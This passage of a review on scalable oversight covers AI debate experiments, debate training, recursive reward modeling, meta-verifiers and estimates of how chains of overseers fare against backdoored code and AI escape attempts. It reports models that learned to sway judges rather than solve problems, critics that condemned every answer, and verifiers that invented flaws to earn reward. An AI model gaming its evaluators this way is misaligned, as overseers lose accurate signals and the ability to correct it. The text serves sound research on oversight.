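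They scored the judges by macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", F1 combines precision P (how often the verdict is right when the judge gives it) and recall R (how often the judge gives the verdict when it is right) as 2PR/(P + R). Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. A judge that approves everything scores poorly on it. If 60% of solutions are correct, such a judge is right 60% of the time, but its F1 is 0.75 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.375.

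| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | +10.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | +10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | +7.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +0.6 |

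Only the first three of the five pairings clearly gained from debate. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the team reviewed under consultancy, but in only 16–31% under debate. Because the same two pairings had both problems, and there were only five pairings, we can't tell whether the critic's skill or the judge's checking matters more.

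Showing the judge the rebuttals made no measurable difference compared with showing it only the solution and the critic's opening statement. For judging finished answers, the useful part of this debate was therefore a single critique, much like the ones OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write.

In a later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) added mathematics and reported gains on five of eight pairings. One of the gains on mathematics looks doubtful. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw the solution with no further argument. Consultancy, in which the solver defends its own answer, had lowered the judge's score, and debate only avoided that drop.

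The update also reports that, on code, the stronger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The problems that fool a critic are probably harder, which would explain some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly agreeing with the critic without checking. One commenter objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't an opponent, and that the setup is closer to an assisted grader than to debate. Elasky and colleagues accept that their version isn't adversarial. Their results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a critic tries to win at any cost.

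### Training models by debate

That question comes up as soon as debate is used for training, its original purpose. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had an early success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, after another researcher's earlier attempt had produced no significant gain. But they assigned the debaters' positions, so the training couldn't show whether debate improves a model's own answers.

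Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this directly at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces human raters. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In debate training, the model played both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who criticizes her solution; the baseline left Bob out. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the rest.

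At its best point in training, Alice's accuracy on new problems was 74.74% with debate and 72.63% without. A model that trained on the true answers reached 77.30%, which serves as a rough ceiling. Debate therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

of the gap. This sounds like more than it is, because the gap was small to begin with. The ceiling also comes from a single training run, and if that run had peaked one point higher, the figure would be 37%.

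The results after the peak matter much more. Without Bob, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to sway the judge instead of solving the problems. The judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Kenton and colleagues could see the peak because they had the right answers. Nobody has the right answers for the tasks that scalable oversight is meant for, so developers wouldn't know when to stop training. A method that still works well at the end of training is more useful to them than one with a slightly higher peak that they can't find.

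The stability depended on keeping Bob's critiques short. In early experiments without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem because the judge was biased toward long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop an honest critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training teaches players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Even when the prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions, he had almost stopped doing so by late in training because he got no reward for it.

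Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on easier mathematics problems, with a small Llama model as the judge. The proposed solutions improved more than they did under consultancy. But the critic learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. Solutions probably kept improving because the judge was still most likely to accept a correct one.

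Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which always reward the critic for a rejection and give it the last word. They report one run of each kind and make no claim about which method is better. Kenton and colleagues note that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, which left it less to learn about mathematics. Kenton and colleagues' critic also had the last word and the same incentive, so the word limits may explain much of the difference, but neither team isolated their effect.

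Rebuttals may matter more in training than they did in Elasky and colleagues' tests. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge so that it could hardly solve the problems alone, letting Alice reply to Bob kept the judge more reliable and the solutions more accurate. The reply made no difference with the normal judge.

It isn't clear that the critic needs training. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by sampling many attempts and keeping the ones that did best with the judge. They found that extra rounds made the judge harder to exploit, but improving the solver against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, fixed critics did no better than having no critic. If Gould and colleagues are right, developers could get most of the benefit without rewarding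 a critic for winning, the incentive that produced the worst behavior in both training studies.

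## Recursive reward modeling: using evaluated systems to evaluate harder work

A critic or a pair of debaters gives people one layer of help. Recursive reward modeling would add more layers. People would first train a system on work they can judge, then use it to help them judge and train a more capable one. Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind proposed the method in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), five years before the grants.

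### How the recursion works

The first step is ordinary RLHF on a task that people can judge without help. In the second step, the trained system helps people rate a new system's work on a harder task. The first system might summarize a long output, look up background information or answer a smaller question that the person has split off. The second system then helps people train a third, and so on.

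Leike and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take people far too long, so they would need help to rate them. With three levels, the training could go like this:

1. A system learns to summarize single chapters and list what each character does. A person can read the chapter and rate the result.
2. A second system learns to write reports on whole novels, such as whether the main character changes for believable reasons. The person rates each report using the first system's chapter summaries, and looks up a few passages.
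3. A third system learns to write novels. The person rates each one using the second system's reports on its plot, characters and prose, without reading it from start to finish.

People give the ratings at every level, but they do a smaller share of the checking at each successive level. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which each manager evaluates only the people directly below them.

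They also borrow an analogy from the theory behind debate. A person judging alone can handle claims like "there is a plan that works", because the system supplies the plan and the person checks it. With one helper to look for objections, the person can also handle "there is a plan that survives every objection". Each further level adds another "there is" or "for every", which would cover most statements that mathematicians care about. However, the analogy assumes that the helpers are perfect.

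### Whether judging stays easier

The argument works only if each helper has a simpler and narrower task than the system it helps to judge. Leike and colleagues think the novel example meets this condition, because each helper examines one aspect of the book and writes much less text. They admit that the condition fails for yes-or-no questions, which anybody can answer without effort, but expect it to hold if the system must also explain its answer.

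There is some evidence for this in mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to hard problems and then checked their own steps. They consistently judged a larger share of steps accurately than they had written correctly. But a model that approved every step would score the same on both measures, so the result shows only that the models noticed some of their own mistakes.

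Producing an answer can also be easier than judging one when a question has many right answers, as *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out. For example, anyone can draw two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links. But if someone else draws two large networks with the same number of links, it may be much harder to tell whether their structures differ. Whether judging is easier therefore depends on the task, and a long chain of evaluators requires judging to be easier at every level.

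The checks must also cover everything that matters. If no helper checks the dialogue, the novel-writing system can write arbitrarily bad dialogue. Leike and colleagues suggest having one system propose a list of checks and another identify what is missing. This works only if the second system finds the omissions.

### How errors build up

Leike and colleagues leave open whether one helper's mistakes cause larger mistakes in the next system. If each level independently has a 5% chance of an error, and no later level corrects it, the chance that a chain of n levels has no errors is 0.95^n, or about 86% for three levels and 60% for ten.

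Real error rates can be much higher than 5%. In *Counsel* (2026), human annotators graded AI critiques of AI agents' work, and critiques by one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, had a precision of only about 60%.

One remedy is to use several checkers at each level. If three checkers are each wrong 5% of the time, independently, a majority vote is wrong only 0.7% of the time, and a ten-level chain is free of errors 93% of the time. The three also disagree in about 14% of cases, so people can focus their review on those.

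But suppose the same 5% of cases fool all three. The vote is then wrong 5% of the time, and it is always unanimous, so people get no warning. If those cases also fool every level, the whole chain fails less often than with independent errors (5% of the time instead of 40%). That 5% will probably grow, though, because a system in training earns rewards for work that gets past its checkers, so it will tend to produce more of those cases.

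*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models' errors overlap, more so among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Using models from several developers may not help much, however. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. People are more useful as a second opinion. On the safety tasks that Shi and colleagues studied, the correlation between errors was 0.60 for two models (Claude Sonnet and Gemini) and 0.41 for a model paired with people.

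*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* applies the same concern to a plan in which each generation of AI provides the evidence that the next is safe. People who treat related pieces of evidence as independent may become far too confident, even if each piece is sound. The paper warns that neither recursive reward modeling nor debate has a good way to combine such evidence.

### Summarizing whole books

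OpenAI had tried a version of the idea two years before the grants. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to summarize books, mostly novels, averaging over 100,000 words. A fixed program cut each book into sections. The model summarized the sections, then summarized batches of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book.

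The team trained the model on example summaries written by people and on their comparisons of pairs of the model's summaries. Above the lowest level, these people read only the summaries from the level below. Having them read the books instead would have cost over 50 times as much per judgment.

For the final test, the team chose 40 popular books from 2020 that the model hadn't seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, scores that some human summaries also received. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events.

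Errors did build up, and whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries at any single step. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model saw only that passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". People compared each summary only with the text it was made from, so a person checking the next level up would have had no reason to doubt the proposal. The method could also miss a theme such as growing resentment if each sign of it was too minor to appear in a chapter summary.

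The most discouraging result for recursive reward modeling is that training on only the first batch of sections and their combined summary worked about as well as training on the whole tree. The last model trained on the whole tree was also worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues showed that splitting a task can make it practical for people to judge, but not that human feedback on the higher levels improves the result.

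### Critiques of critiques

The CriticGPT research did not settle whether a second level would help. McAleese and colleagues called critique "only the first step" of recursive reward modeling. They did not know when to add another step, or whether critiques would work for this purpose at all.

One possible second step is to criticize the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 university graduates and multiple-choice questions, mostly from Chinese exams. Some participants answered the questions directly. Others saw two of these answers and the reasoning behind them, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. At the next level, participants also saw two critiques. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for direct answers to 83% for critiques, 91% for critiques of critiques and 94% after one more level.

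Much of this gain came from having more people work on each question. Across five exams, critiques of critiques did only zero to four percentage points better than a vote among several first-level critiques that took the same total effort. Each exam had 64 questions, so four points is fewer than three questions.

In a second experiment, AI models wrote the answers and critiques, and people judged only the last stage. The questions were hard enough that the models did better than people working alone.

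| Exam and model | People alone | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People were more accurate than the AI work they were reviewing in 10 of the 12 comparisons. But the last level of help lowered their accuracy in three of the four settings. Each drop was only one to three questions, so these drops may be due to chance. Still, the first level produced most of the gain, and the results give little reason to expect much from a fourth or fifth level.

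Models did worse than people as judges of critiques. Wen, Lou and colleagues tested critics on questions that the models often got wrong. Given two wrong answers, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the right answer only 1.1% of the time, and at the two higher levels it recovered from two wrong critiques less than 2% of the time. When one input was right and the other wrong, it succeeded only 52–56% of the time. These are small models by current standards, but shared errors would pass through a chain in this way, because nothing in the later discussion would reveal a mistake that both inputs contain.

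No 2026 study appears to have tested several levels of trained helpers with human judges. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) calls the experimental support for recursive reward modeling and debate limited. Shi and colleagues came closest to such a test by adapting recursive reward modeling's method of dividing tasks. Their helper, Gemini, could divide unresolved parts further, but nobody had trained it for this role on human ratings.

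On questions about different cultures, Gemini had also already filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it had filled in all of them, leaving people only to check its answers. On detailed plans for unsafe actions, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 84.9% when the task was divided.

### Verifying the verifier

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has successfully used a second level in training on mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a verifier to describe the problems in a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's reward was 1 − |its score − the experts' score|, so it could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if the problems it described didn't exist.

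To close the loophole, experts rated the verifier's written analyses, and the team trained a meta-verifier to predict these ratings. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. If the verifier correctly scores a proof 0.5 but makes up the flaw, a rating of 0 from the meta-verifier reduces its reward from 1 to 0. The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. Because the verifier was trained to earn high ratings from the meta-verifier, it may partly have learned to raise them without improving its analyses.

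The team then used both models to label new proofs. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every problem it reported. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no reported problem held up, it received full marks. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labeling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments.

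The resulting model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's own grading. This is the best evidence so far that checking a reported flaw can be easier than finding it, and that developers can use this difference in difficulty to train a stronger system.

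It is weaker evidence about work that people can't judge, because experts could grade the proofs and analyses themselves, and automation mainly saved them time. The same model learned to verify proofs and to check the verification, and the team built the proof writer from it, so all three may share blind spots. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that judge other AI judges, concludes that shared blind spots limit the value of stacking judges, because the judges mostly check for consistency rather than truth.

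Repeated checking also has drawbacks. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes another verifier trained with a meta-verifier. This verifier accepts a proof only if the proof passes all eight separate checks. If each check independently missed a flaw half the time, all eight would miss it only once in 256 cases. But if each also wrongly rejected 5% of correct proofs, about a third of correct proofs would fail. Repetition doesn't help catch a flaw that every check misses.

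According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. That claim depends on how scalable oversight is defined, since OpenAI's code reviewer builds on CriticGPT. But neither that reviewer nor DeepSeek's training gives human judges several levels of help.

### Chains of overseers

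Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well a chain might work if the systems being overseen tried to defeat it. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent, and rated the players using the Elo system from chess. A player rated A beats one rated B with probability 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), so a player with a 400-point lead wins about 10 games out of 11.

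The team rated each model separately as an overseer and as an opponent in each game, and compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena. They then calculated the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points stronger in general ability, using the best number of intermediate steps. At each step, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step.

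| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Help the other villagers identify a secret killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden behavior in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge would get 50% by flipping a coin. The estimates fall further as the gap in ability grows.

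Intermediate steps can help a great deal in theory. If three steps each have an 80% chance of success, the overall chance is 51%, compared with perhaps 30% for a single step. But Engels and colleagues find that one step is usually best when the opponent has the advantage even against an equally capable overseer, because every extra step is another chance for the overseer to lose.

The team tested single steps, never a whole chain, and multiplied the probabilities, which assumes that failures are independent. There were no human overseers, and the opponents were deceptive only because they were instructed to be. The hidden behavior in the programs was often obvious to people, so a human overseer might have done better there.

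The calculation also leaves out the hardest part of the proposal. Catching a model that hides a backdoor doesn't make it honest, but the calculation assumes that a model that loses to its overseer can be trusted to oversee the next one. In recursive reward modeling, people would have to use what the overseer found to train a better model, and the games did not test whether that works.
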